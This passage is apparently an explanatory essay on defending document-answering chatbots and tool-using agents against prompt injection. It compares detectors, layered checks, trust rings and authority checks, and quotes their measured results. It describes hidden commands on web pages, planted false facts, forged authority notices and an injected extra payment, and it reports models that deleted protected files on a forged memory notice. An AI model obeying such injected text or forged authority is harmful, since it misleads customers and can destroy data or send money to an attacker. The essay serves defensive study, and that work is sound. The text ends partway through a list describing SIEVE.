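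The manual is the only proper source for the shop's return period, so the number of other websites that disagree with it is irrelevant. If nine of them state 90 days, a vote would release that wrong answer by nine votes to one, a lead of 8. ReliabilityRAG's basic method would also choose the wrong answer, because it uses ranking only to break ties between sets of equal size. Even if the manual ranked first, two lower-ranked pages that agreed on 90 days would outvote it.

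## Can a detector decide which text is an attack?

Counting votes among passages protects an answer only while hostile passages are a minority. A gate can instead try to recognise and remove hostile text, or look for its effects in the draft. It usually does this with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score text, and blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Rai's detector for injected commands works this way. Simpler gates look for known attack phrases, and some gates use a second language model to judge the text. The attacker's text can sway that model's verdict because the model has to process it, as Kokkula, Aashishkumar and colleagues acknowledge in *Palisade* (2024).

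### One question through three layers

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers from documents and has detectors at three points. Suppose the shop installs this design. A customer asks how many days they have to return an item, and the retriever fetches a web page with a hidden command telling the chatbot to say 90 days.

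1. **Input check.** Code compares the customer's question with a library of attack phrases, and a small classifier scores it. The system can block the question, replace the suspicious part, or pass it on with a flag for the output check. This question is innocent, so it goes through.
2. **Context check.** A shorter phrase library scans each retrieved passage, and the system drops or flags any match. It then labels each part of the prompt as coming from the operator, the retriever or the user, and tells the model not to let lower-ranked text override the operator. If the page words its command as a mild suggestion, the scan will probably miss it, and the defence then depends on the model respecting the labels.
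3. **Output check.** Code blocks a draft that closely resembles the operator's secret instructions or contains phrases typical of a hijacked model. Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier, scores the draft for harmful content. The system also measures how far the draft departs from a sample reply in the chatbot's normal style.

The draft "You have 90 days" would probably pass the whole output check because it leaks nothing, contains nothing the classifier counts as harmful, and matches the shop's tone. The check looks for the usual signs of a successful attack, which don't include a wrong return period. A planted fact would get through for the same reason.

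Ahmed and colleagues tested every combination of layers on 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions, and averaged the results over GPT-4o and two smaller open models:

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and context | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
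| Context and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The last false-alarm figure is hard to believe. A false alarm here is a harmless question that any layer blocks or alters. The input check receives each question first and unchanged, so the full system's false-alarm rate should be at least the 5.1% that this check produces alone. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the context check removes injections before they reach the output check, but that wouldn't reduce false alarms, because harmless questions contain no injections. The attack counts are also inconsistent, since the sources they describe supply 2,240 attacks and their dataset lists 2,840.

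Many of the attacks were also paraphrases of one another, so the test may have included rewordings of attacks from the training data. Even so, 12 of the 32 attacks that beat all three layers used wording the input check had not learnt. Another 8 were documents that contained an implicit suggestion instead of a command. Ahmed and colleagues describe 5 more as attacks spread over several turns of conversation, although each test had only one turn. They did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

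### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. To compare detectors fairly, researchers let each one flag the same share of harmless texts, often 1%, and report the share of attacks it catches (the detection rate at 1% false alarms).

Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a high AUROC can still be a mediocre gate. Ahmed and colleagues' input classifier has an AUROC of 0.94, but at its working threshold it catches 72% of attacks and flags 5.1% of harmless questions.

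Even the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate can overstate how well a detector works. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless texts that it uses for the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile documents and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million documents, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

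In general, if a share p of documents is hostile, and the detector catches a share d of those and flags a share f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are right is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

This share is called precision. For half of the alarms to be right in the example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless documents. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector is this good would require testing it on more than 30,000 harmless documents without a false alarm. If attacks were as rare as in the web scan that Rai cites, about one address in 100,000, and f stayed at 1%, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be right.

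Real detectors also lose precision as attacks become rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes a detector that ranks attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly, but its precision falls from 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that gives 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attackers target 2% of an agent's runs. The mix of harmless runs also matters. This detector's precision would be 11.7% if they were all ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

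The effect of a 1% false alarm rate per passage depends on what the gate does after an alarm. If it drops one passage out of ten and answers from the rest, a false alarm does little harm. If it withholds the answer when any of the ten triggers an alarm, and false alarms occur independently, it will withhold 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of answers when no attack is present.

A phrase list might do reasonably well against the attacks already on the web, because *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) finds that most of them reuse a small set of templates. It may miss an attack written to mislead one particular shop, since that attacker doesn't need to use a template.

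### Stacking detectors

A detector that misses too many attacks can be combined with others. Kokkula and colleagues ran a phrase-based scorer, a trained classifier and a language model on each prompt, and treated the prompt as an attack if any of the three flagged it. They report that the combination missed fewer attacks than any single detector but raised more false alarms than they wanted.

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But attacks vary in difficulty, and the ones that fool one detector tend to fool the others. Imagine that 80% of attacks are obvious and each detector misses 5% of them, while 20% are subtle and each detector misses 80% of those. Each still misses 20% overall. Even if chance alone decides which detector misses which attack within each group, the share that gets past all three is

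0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 10.25%,

nearly 13 times the figure for full independence. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 51% of them through.

Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If three detectors each flag 1% of harmless documents and rarely flag the same ones, together they flag nearly 3%. If 1 document in 10,000 is hostile, about 0.3% of their combined alarms would be correct, compared with 0.8% for one detector alone.

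Engineers have known for decades that separately built systems can share failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this finding to Knight and Leveson, whose measurements showed that different versions of the same program did not fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model break its safety rules. It found that two detectors that used the same model's internal activity at different depths had strongly correlated failures (coefficient 0.646). That was only 0.026 above the paper's baseline, so the detectors' shared design seems to explain little of the correlation.

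The three layers in Ahmed and colleagues' test stopped more attacks together than they would if they worked independently. Used alone, the input, context and output checks let through 62%, 73% and 54% of the attacks that succeed with no checks. Multiplying these shares predicts an attack success rate of 17.3% for the full system, but the measured rate was 11.3%. The separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction is 60.1, so Ahmed and colleagues are wrong to claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Layers can do better than independence predicts if they cover different attacks, and the input check doesn't scan the documents that the context check does. This difference in coverage is a better reason to stack them than the number of layers. The input and output checks overlap more, and together they did slightly worse than independence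 predicts, with an attack success rate of 26.7% instead of 23.9%.

### The same detector on four test sets

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on four sets. They also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf safeguard, without retraining it. These are the detection rates at 5% false alarms for LLM Guard and two of their own detectors, one based on the language model DeBERTa and one that only weighs how often words and word pairs occur:

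| Test set | DeBERTa | Word frequencies | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training sources | 94% | 62% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | 60% | 54% | 0.3% |
| A large standard injection benchmark | 29% | 15% | 33% |

DeBERTa does best in the top row and LLM Guard does best in the bottom row, so a buyer who looked at only one of these rows would choose a detector based on which row it was. The top row is the least reliable because it includes only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% limit on false alarms allows only two. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 points.

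The third set was the hardest for LLM Guard. Its harmless prompts come from NotInject and contain words such as "ignore" and "system". At a 5% false alarm rate, LLM Guard caught 1 of the 339 attacks (0.3%), and at 1% it caught none. It evidently scored some harmless prompts at least as high as nearly every attack, so no threshold could separate the two. The second row is weaker evidence against LLM Guard, because its developers built it to find injections, and many of the prompts in that row ask for something harmful without trying to override any instruction.

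None of the detectors Akinrele and Gowda built caught more than about 12% of attacks on the standard benchmark with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A shop testing a detector on its own documents should include harmless ones that read like commands.

### An attack that is present and an attack that works

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the attacks two production detectors missed succeeded about as often as the attacks they caught, at rates of 39% to 44% and 37% to 46% respectively. The detectors let through 53% to 68% of all the attacks that worked. A detector that misses many attacks would be more useful if the ones it missed were mainly weak.

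Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, looked at detectors that measure what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt. They ran 2,000 indirect injections on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and had another language model judge whether each response had carried out the attacker's instruction. They then calculated AUROC separately for the attacks that failed and those that succeeded, against the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

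| Method | What it measures | Qwen: failed / succeeded | Gemma: failed / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Traces of an injection at the end of the prompt | 0.90 / 0.64 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts inside the model | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.52 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention shifting away from the trusted task | 0.69 / 0.95 | 0.64 / 0.89 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has met an injection | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
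| Role probe | Outside text that the model represents as system text | 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at finding attacks that failed, while the other three were better at finding attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey argue that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace but is easy for the model to reject, whereas a subtle one may leave a weaker trace and influence the answer more. On Gemma, J-Lens performed close to chance on the attacks that succeeded.

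They cite similar results from Qin and colleagues, whose detector perfectly separated prompts with injections from those without (AUROC 1.000). The same detector's score was much worse at predicting which injections would succeed (0.707), while a detector trained on whether injections succeeded reached 0.953. A model may also recognise an attack without resisting it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a model had encountered an injection and their probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

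Part of the pattern in the table may come from how Gupta and Tembey built their attack set. They replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all using the same kind of added text. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a method could score well there partly by detecting the added text. But they make up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where the two groups of methods differ in the same direction, so the added text can't explain the whole pattern. The study tests only one prompt format and changes some methods from their original design. Its AUROC figures don't show how the methods would perform at a 1% false alarm rate. All five methods need access to the model's internal activity, which a shop that rents a model through an online interface doesn't have.

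### Documents contain legitimate instructions

Many detectors effectively test whether a text contains an instruction. *AlignSentinel* (2026) points out that this produces false alarms, because some instructions in documents agree with the task. The shop's manual, for example, might contain an instruction for staff to check the receipt before confirming a return. *AlignSentinel* therefore sorts text into three classes: instructions that fit the higher-priority instruction, instructions that conflict with it, and text with no instruction.

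One document can contain both kinds of instruction, so a single verdict on the whole document must be wrong about one of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, trained models to judge each instruction separately. They took real emails, medical guidelines and other texts, and inserted a helpful instruction, a hostile one or both. A second model checked whether each response had followed each instruction, and the training rewarded following the helpful ones and penalised following the hostile ones. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with two earlier defences for comparison:

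| Version | Hostile instructions rejected | Helpful instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| SecAlign | 81.8% | 56.9% |
| ReasAlign | 83.5% | 77.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | 91.2% | 89.5% |

SecAlign made the model safer largely by making it ignore all outside instructions. For the new method, it was important to mix hostile and helpful instructions in the same training document. When Shi and colleagues put them in separate documents, the model rejected 82.6% of the hostile instructions and followed 84.2% of the helpful ones. The new method's advantage was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where ReasAlign rejected slightly more hostile instructions than the new method (93.1% against 92.8%) but followed fewer helpful ones (87.3% against 91.7%).

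But training also lowered the share of harmless NotInject prompts that the Qwen model handled correctly, from 93.2% with no defence to 88.8%. SecAlign handled only 72.8% correctly. Shi and colleagues also warn that their hostile instructions came with phrases from a fixed catalogue, so the results may overstate protection against attacks written for this particular model. The model that answers also makes the judgment itself, rather than relying on a gate outside it.

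Shi and colleagues count an instruction as helpful if it is relevant to the user's request and safe. "Tell customers they have 90 days to return goods" is relevant to the customer's question and looks safe. The assistant should follow that sentence if the shop's manager put it in the manual, but ignore it if a stranger put it on a web page. A detector that sees only the words has to give the sentence the same score in both cases.

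## Can the source of a text settle what authority it has?

A gate can set a text's authority by the channel it arrived on, using the text's provenance (the record of where it came from), which is unavailable to a detector that is given only the words. If the manager's rules reach the assistant through one channel and web pages through another, a command on a web page has no authority, however its author words it.

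### Ranked channels

Shkolnikov applied this principle in a system built around an unmodified language model. Each channel has a fixed trust level, called a ring. The operator's instruction ranks highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and text from the web or tools. In the shop, these would be the assistant's rules, the customer's question, the manual and other people's web pages.

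A monitor, written in ordinary code, labels each input with its ring and applies five rules:

1. A value made from several inputs takes the lowest ring among them.
2. A ring can rise only through a separate authority token, which the text in a channel cannot forge.
3. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it have a high enough ring.
4. Every stored value carries its own label, so saving a web page to a file and reading it back does not make it more trusted.
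5. The task comes from the instruction on the highest ring present.

The first rule follows Biba's 1977 rule for protecting trustworthy data from less trustworthy data. If the model reads both the manual and a web page, its draft gets the web page's ring, even if every word came from the manual. A web page with text identifying it as the shop's manual also keeps its low ring, because the monitor ignores such text.

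Placing the customer above the manual in the order of channels makes sense for requests, since customers decide what to ask, but it would be a mistake for facts. A customer's claim that the return period was 90 days would then outrank the shop's own document. Shkolnikov uses a prompt to tell the model that a request is not a source of facts, but the monitor does not enforce that prompt. The shop could declare a different order, such as one in the paper that puts the operator's data above the user's request and anything the user has pasted in at the bottom. The published tests used only the original order.

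### What the model still does

The monitor compares labels and does not interpret text, so the model has to do that work. It first rewrites each input below the operator's ring as plain statements, keeping facts and dropping commands, a step Shkolnikov calls passivation. It then carries out the operator's task using the rewritten passages. Each passage sits in a block marked with its ring and a random code generated for that request, so that a web page cannot imitate the marking of a more trusted block.

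In the paper's example, the operator wants a summary of information about the Sydney Opera House, including whether it offers guided tours. A document gives the architect and the completion date. A web page mentions tours in several languages, then includes an instruction for the model to print a certain phrase. The answer does not follow the instruction and reports the tours "according to a web source".

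The answer also mentions the building's shell-like roof, which neither printed passage mentions. The model presumably learnt about the roof in training, which isn't one of the ranked channels. The statement is true, but the example shows that ranking the sources does not ensure that every statement comes from one of them. The shop would still need to check that the manual supports the answer.

### The proof

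With so few rings, a program can try every combination. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 arrangements of inputs and found none in which a less trusted input changed the operator's task or authorised an action. Adding an input can only lower the combined ring or leave it unchanged, so the result extends to longer chains of processing.

The proof assumes that the monitor works, that the application labels each channel correctly, and that the component that carries out actions follows the monitor's decisions. It assumes nothing about the model, so the result would hold even if the supplier had trained the model to cooperate with attackers. The monitor comes close to Anderson's 1972 standard because its comparison of ring labels is small enough to verify completely.

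However, the claim that untrusted text cannot change the task means only that the monitor always passes the operator's task to the model, which may still do something else. In one test, the task was to summarise the relationship between two characters, but the model followed an injected instruction and wrote a haiku. Shkolnikov counts this as a failure of the text defence, not a breach of authority, because the monitor had held the correct task throughout.

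The proof doesn't cover the wording of the answer because the model reads the less trusted passages while it writes. The monitor can work out the answer's ring, but "30 days" and "90 days" get the same ring if they come from the same inputs. For a system that deletes files, preventing untrusted text from triggering an action removes the worst outcomes. But the shop's assistant only answers questions, so the proof covers none of its output.

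The shop could use the ring to block any answer about returns that ranks below the manual. But the gate would then block "You have 30 days" whenever the prompt had included a web page, so in practice the shop would have to keep web pages out of the prompt for these questions. That would guarantee protection against hidden commands and planted facts on those pages, but it would also exclude any useful information they contained.

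### The measurements

Shkolnikov measured the text defence on Gemma 4 26B, using material that had played no part in tuning the prompts. The ranges are 95% intervals:

| Test | Model alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions resisted | 27% | 94% (88–97%) |
| Planted false facts kept out | 67% | 82% (67–91%) |
| More trusted source followed in a conflict | 52% | 100% (91–100%) |
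| Fact found only on the web credited to the web | 0% | 92% (75–98%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed well | 77% | 73% |

The figures in the first row depend on how the answers were scored. Another language model judged whether each answer had carried out the injected instruction. With a plain search for the attacker's phrase, the increase is 25% to 85%, partly because the search counts answers that quote the phrase while declining to obey it. The last row covers only 30 tasks, so the fall from 77% to 73% is a difference of one task.

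In a further test, attackers driven by a different model could revise their attempts up to ten times. The system resisted 87% of attacks whether the attacker knew how the defence worked or saw only the system's answers. With 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker, the confidence interval for each rate runs from 70% to 95%, so the test doesn't establish that adapting helped the attackers. No attacker triggered an action, as the proof requires. Shkolnikov ran these attacks personally and has invited others to try attacking the system.

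The improvement against planted facts is too small to distinguish from chance, but when two channels disagreed, the system followed the more trusted one in all 40 cases. This suggests that it would choose the manual's 30-day return period over a web page's 90-day one. If the manual didn't mention gift cards and a web page invented a return period for them, the best result would be an answer that attributed the false period to the web. The system would also follow a misprint in the manual over a correct web page, because it ranks sources by trust without checking which is right.

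### A limit on what evidence can change

A gate that chooses from a fixed list of options can have a stronger guarantee than one that releases free text, because an attacker can try to change which option it chooses but can't influence the wording. Jev, the small verifier compared with Astra earlier, is a commercial model of this type. It takes instructions, a text and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option.

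In *TrustJev*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a model of this type that gives the policy and the evidence separate roles. In their example, a firm automatically approves refunds of service fees up to $5 and sends larger requests to a person. The policy sets the limit and the customer's email supplies the amount. An email asking for $200 should go to a person even if it contains an instruction to skip the checks.

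TrustJev puts each option into the model's input twice. The first copy has access only to the policy, because the software blocks the model's attention from that copy to the evidence at every layer. This copy produces the option's policy score, a. The second copy also has access to the evidence, and helps to produce a correction, r, which the model adds to a. The model calculates a budget, β, from the policy and the options alone, and then limits each correction with the formula

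r = β × tanh(e − ē).

Here e is the option's raw evidence score, ē is the average of those scores across the options, and tanh is a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. The correction therefore stays between −β and β, however extreme the email makes e. β is calculated without the email, so the email can't raise that limit.

Suppose the policy scores put one option ahead of the next by m. In the worst case, the evidence lowers the leader by β and raises the runner-up by β, so the final lead is at least m − 2β. The policy's choice therefore survives any evidence if

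m > 2β.

The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the vote among passages.

For example, a firm's policy might send every request for compensation in cash to a person. Suppose the policy scores are 2.4 for manual review and 0.8 for approval, a lead of 1.6:

| Budget β | Lowest score for review | Highest score for approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | Review always wins, by at least 0.2 |
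| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | Approval could win, by up to 0.4 |

With the larger budget, the rule no longer guarantees that review wins, though it may still win in practice because most emails would not push both corrections to their limits. The guarantee also covers only whether the policy's choice stands. If training had left the policy scores favouring the wrong option, a lead above 2β would prevent the corrections from reversing it.

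### When the decision depends on facts

When the $5 limit applies, the right decision depends on the amount in the email. If the policy score for manual review led by more than 2β, even a genuine request for $3 would go to a person. Xu and colleagues therefore train the policy scores to be nearly equal in such cases, so that the evidence determines the decision.

In the researchers' own benchmark, the trained model's m exceeded 2β in every case that the policy alone could settle, and in none that needed facts. On one set of questions that needed facts, m − 2β was about −16.6, close to the minimum of about −17.1 that the design allows with three options, so the evidence had nearly as much influence as possible. The guarantee covers none of these decisions. TrustJev still got more than 99% of them right under attack, but that must be a result of its training, since the 2β rule offered no protection.

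A false claim can change the decision in the same way as a true one. If a customer asks for a refund of a $4 fee that the firm never charged, TrustJev should approve the request, because the policy allows it on the stated facts. Xu and colleagues don't count this as an attack, because they define an attack as an insertion that leaves the relevant facts unchanged. The shop's return period is similar. The policy can tell the assistant to answer from the evidence, but the manual and the planted page are both evidence, and TrustJev doesn't rank one part of the evidence above another.

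### TrustJev against 14 other systems

Xu and colleagues built TrustJev on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They compared it with 14 systems: Jev, two open decision models (each with and without further training), four injection defences adapted to the task, and five versions of ordinary training.

The tests used three datasets. TensorTrust comes from an online game in which people wrote attacks on one another's access checks. In IHEval, the model must identify the language of a text, or the shortest username in a list, while the material contains conflicting instructions. The researchers built the third, AuthorityEvidenceBench, from authorisation rules written in ordinary language. They also wrote the rules as code, which recomputes the correct decision whenever a fact changes.

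The score combines accuracy with and without attacks, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low:

| Dataset | TrustJev | Best of the other 14 |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | 90.11 | 89.06 |
| IHEval | 99.44 | 98.87 |
| AuthorityEvidenceBench | 99.46 | 98.59 |

These gaps are small for averages over three training runs, but separating policy from evidence does seem to help. When Xu and colleagues let the policy scores depend on the evidence, the result on AuthorityEvidenceBench fell to 95.18. When they kept the separation but removed the limit on corrections, it fell to 97.24.

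TrustJev's advantage was larger when each test case came with 32 attacks and the model had to decide correctly under all of them. TrustJev did so in 95.77% of cases. The next best system, a further-trained version of the open model Kev, did so in 80.98%, although the two were only 2.18 percentage points apart on a single attack. Small error rates add up over repeated attempts, so a model that independently resisted each attack 99% of the time would resist all 32 only about 72% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the result for 32 attacks is more informative than the single-attack accuracy. But the researchers fixed all 32 attacks in advance, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't establish resistance to attackers who adapt.

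Xu and colleagues also tested TrustJev on 178 real system alerts from a group of companies, adding instructions meant to make serious alerts look minor or minor ones look serious. TrustJev classified 97.65% of the attacked versions correctly. A simpler program that extracted facts from each alert and applied fixed rules to them classified 61.63% correctly. It made errors because the inserted text corrupted the extracted facts, even though that text could not change the rules.

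### Models that judge authority themselves

Another approach is to train the model to decide what it may do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters to write out a permission check before each answer. Authorisation here means permission to access. The application attaches permission labels to users, documents and tools. The model writes down which permission the request needs and which the user has, concludes whether they match, and then answers or refuses.

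The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. On a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, the two larger models gave an unauthorised answer at most 0.27% of the time, even when the prompt used persuasion or other tricks. But the smallest model answered 6.5% of requests from users with no special permissions, and up to 9.1% when the prompt used such tricks. For users who had permission, accuracy on a general knowledge test was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

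All of these attacks were direct injection. The check wouldn't stop a command hidden on a public web page, because the customer has permission to see the page.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the written check affects the answer by forcing the check to report a mismatch for a user who had permission. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%, which is good evidence that the answer depends on the check. An attacker who could insert a false match might therefore obtain an answer, but the experiment covered only changes that led to refusal. If every document already has a label, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the label with the user's permissions before the model sees the document. The model is more useful when a question has no label and something first has to work out which permission the question needs.

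*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how models handle claims of authority without this kind of training. In the main experiments, the model could delete files, and its memory contained a forged notice ordering it to delete a directory that another record told it to preserve. The first version, from August 2026, reported that models recognised forged notices and obeyed them anyway. An October revision withdrew that finding because the program that counted recognitions had mostly matched sentences in which the model denied seeing any sign of a forgery.

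The revised paper shows that the same model can behave very differently when the set-up changes:

| What changed | Model | Deletion rate before | Deletion rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an instruction to examine the notice first | GPT-4.1-mini | 4% | 100% |
| Permissive rules replaced by a ban on deletion | o4-mini | 96% | 40.5% |
| User's message placed last instead of a tool's output | GPT-4.1-mini | 28.8% | 5.2% |
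| User's message placed last instead of a tool's output | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 19.2% | 54.8% |

In the last two rows, the same change made one model safer and the other less safe. Each change altered several details at once, so the table doesn't isolate the cause. The results still mean that a shop can't assume a model will behave as it did in someone else's test.

The deletion rate also depended on how Leong counted deletions. Across 14,294 trials on 29 models, it averaged 1.21% under the rule fixed in advance, which counted only commands that named the protected directory. Many models instead deleted the folder containing it. Counting those cases raised the rate to 12.9%, and counting every deletion command raised it to 20.2%. Leong chose the rule that includes the containing folder after seeing the data, but it better reflects the harm, because deleting a folder would normally delete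 everything inside it.

In another test, the notice was a colleague's casual request, which gave a reason but claimed no authority. With permissive rules and no record telling them to preserve the files, all ten models carried it out in at least 71 of 150 trials. The models therefore seem ready to act on requests in their memory even when nobody claims to be in charge.

Leong, an independent researcher working alone, has not released the study's data, and many of the models tested are no longer current. Leong also did not test the models that Li and colleagues trained, which could compare labels supplied by the application and did not have to judge claims in the text. The low failure rates in *Chain-of-Authorization* may hold for its fixed format but not for prompts worded or arranged differently.

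### Is prompt injection unavoidable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data addresses only part of the problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Most legitimate emails also contain requests, so the presence of one doesn't show that the email is an attack. The legitimacy of the request depends on whether the department head really approved the refund.

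Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which people may pass it on. They apply these five elements to an assistant's actions. An attacker can make a false claim about any of them, for example by forging a sender or inventing an approval, that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The assistant can't tell the false claim from a true one, so it must either accept such claims and help some attackers or reject them and fail some honest users.

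The core of this informal argument is easy to make exact. Suppose a true approval and a false one produce the same email, and the gate decides from the email alone. If the gate releases the refund with probability p, attacks succeed with probability p and honest requests fail with probability 1 − p. These error rates always add up to 1, so a better model or a different threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

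*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* uses a more general version of this reasoning. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart from the model's internal representations is

½ × (1 − TV).

TV, the total variation distance, measures how little two distributions overlap. It is 0 when they are identical, which gives an error of 50%, and 1 when they don't overlap, which gives no error. A TV of 0.98 would give an error of 1%. The overlap is certain for individual words, because a word has the same initial representation whether the shop or a stranger wrote it. For the representations that the model builds from context, the paper assumes some overlap without proving it.

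The theorem concerns only models without an enforced separation, so it doesn't apply to the decisions Shkolnikov's monitor makes about actions, or to designs that block attention from untrusted text to the trusted computation, as TrustJev does for its policy scores. *ASIDE* (2025) is an intermediate case. It rotates the representation of every word that arrives as data, so the same word is represented differently in data and in instructions. The application fixes which texts count as data, but the model still processes data and instructions together and has to learn how to treat the difference.

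Shkolnikov claims that neither impossibility argument applies to the monitor's guarantee, because the monitor is outside the model. This is right for the theorem but less convincing for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, because the monitor gives no authority to any approval that arrives in a document, even a genuine one. This stops the attacker, but it also blocks an honest employee's refund when the department head did approve it. Shkolnikov reports no test with genuine approvals in documents, so the 4% loss on ordinary tasks doesn't include such cases.

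Some of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's evidence supports their argument less directly than they suggest. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which was neutral in one email and in the other falsely claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two injection detectors could barely tell the emails apart (AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59), as one would expect from detectors trained to find phrases like "ignore all instructions". When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the claim added about 4 points to a failure that was already common.

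In another experiment, they searched for false context that would persuade a particular email assistant. These attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for prepared attacks. When one message contained two requests and the user had authorised only one, models treated the authorisation as covering both in up to 65% of cases. Channel labels wouldn't separate the two requests, because both arrive in the same message from the same sender.

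The impossibility argument depends on the gate having only the message to go on, a condition Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian include when they describe an agent that has no means to verify a claim. If the department head records approvals in a system that employees can't edit, the gate can check that record and treat the true and false emails differently. The attacker would then have to get into the approval system. Similarly, a customer might tell a shop's assistant that the manager has granted a 90-day return. If managers record such exceptions, the shop can check the claim. If they grant them over the phone and write nothing down, the assistant can't tell which claims are true, so it will have to refuse some valid returns or accept some invalid ones.

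Leong tested a version of this remedy, in which a program outside the model accepted a memory record only if it had a valid digital signature. The program rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned, as expected from its fixed rules. But a signature shows only who sent a record. In a separate test, a sender with valid credentials got the model to delete files in 31 of 42 trials. The credentials covered those files, so the deletions didn't break the program's rules.

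## How does a gate decide when the response is an action?

A gate in front of a payment tool needs to be stricter than one in front of a chat window. A customer who reads "90 days" can still check the manual or ask a member of staff, but a payment takes effect as soon as the tool runs, and the shop may never get the money back. The assistant also can't hedge a payment the way it can hedge a sentence, because the money goes to one account or another.

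Suppose the shop's manager gives the assistant access to the shop's email and bank account, then asks it to pay the latest electricity bill. The bill gives the amount due and the supplier's account number, but an attacker has added a line asking for the same amount to go to a second account as a "service charge". *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show why permission to use a tool is not enough. A defence called ToolFilter allows the payment tool because the request requires it, so both payments go through. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system may send email at all, an injected prompt can make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

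Ranking the sources doesn't distinguish the two payments either, since both account numbers come from the same bill. If the gate refused every payment whose details came from an outside document, it would stop the attacker, but it would also block the electricity payment.

### SIEVE: a plan, a check and a second opinion

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, use ordinary code for the clear cases and a language model for the rest:

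1. Before the assistant reads any outside text, a language model turns the manager's request into a graph of expected tool calls. Here the graph might be: find the latest bill, read it, make one payment.
2. For each argument of each call, the graph records where the value should come from. It can be a fixed value in the request, such as $50, or a named field in an earlier result. If nobody can tell in advance which part of a result will matter, the graph refers to the whole result.
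3. When the assistant proposes a call, code looks for a step in the graph that uses the same tool, is due and has not already run. If exactly one step fits and every argument matches its expected value, the call goes ahead.
4. If no step fits, or a value conflicts with the expected one, the code marks the call as a deviation. If several steps fit, or the code can't work out an expected value, it marks the call as unresolved. Both kinds go to a second layer.
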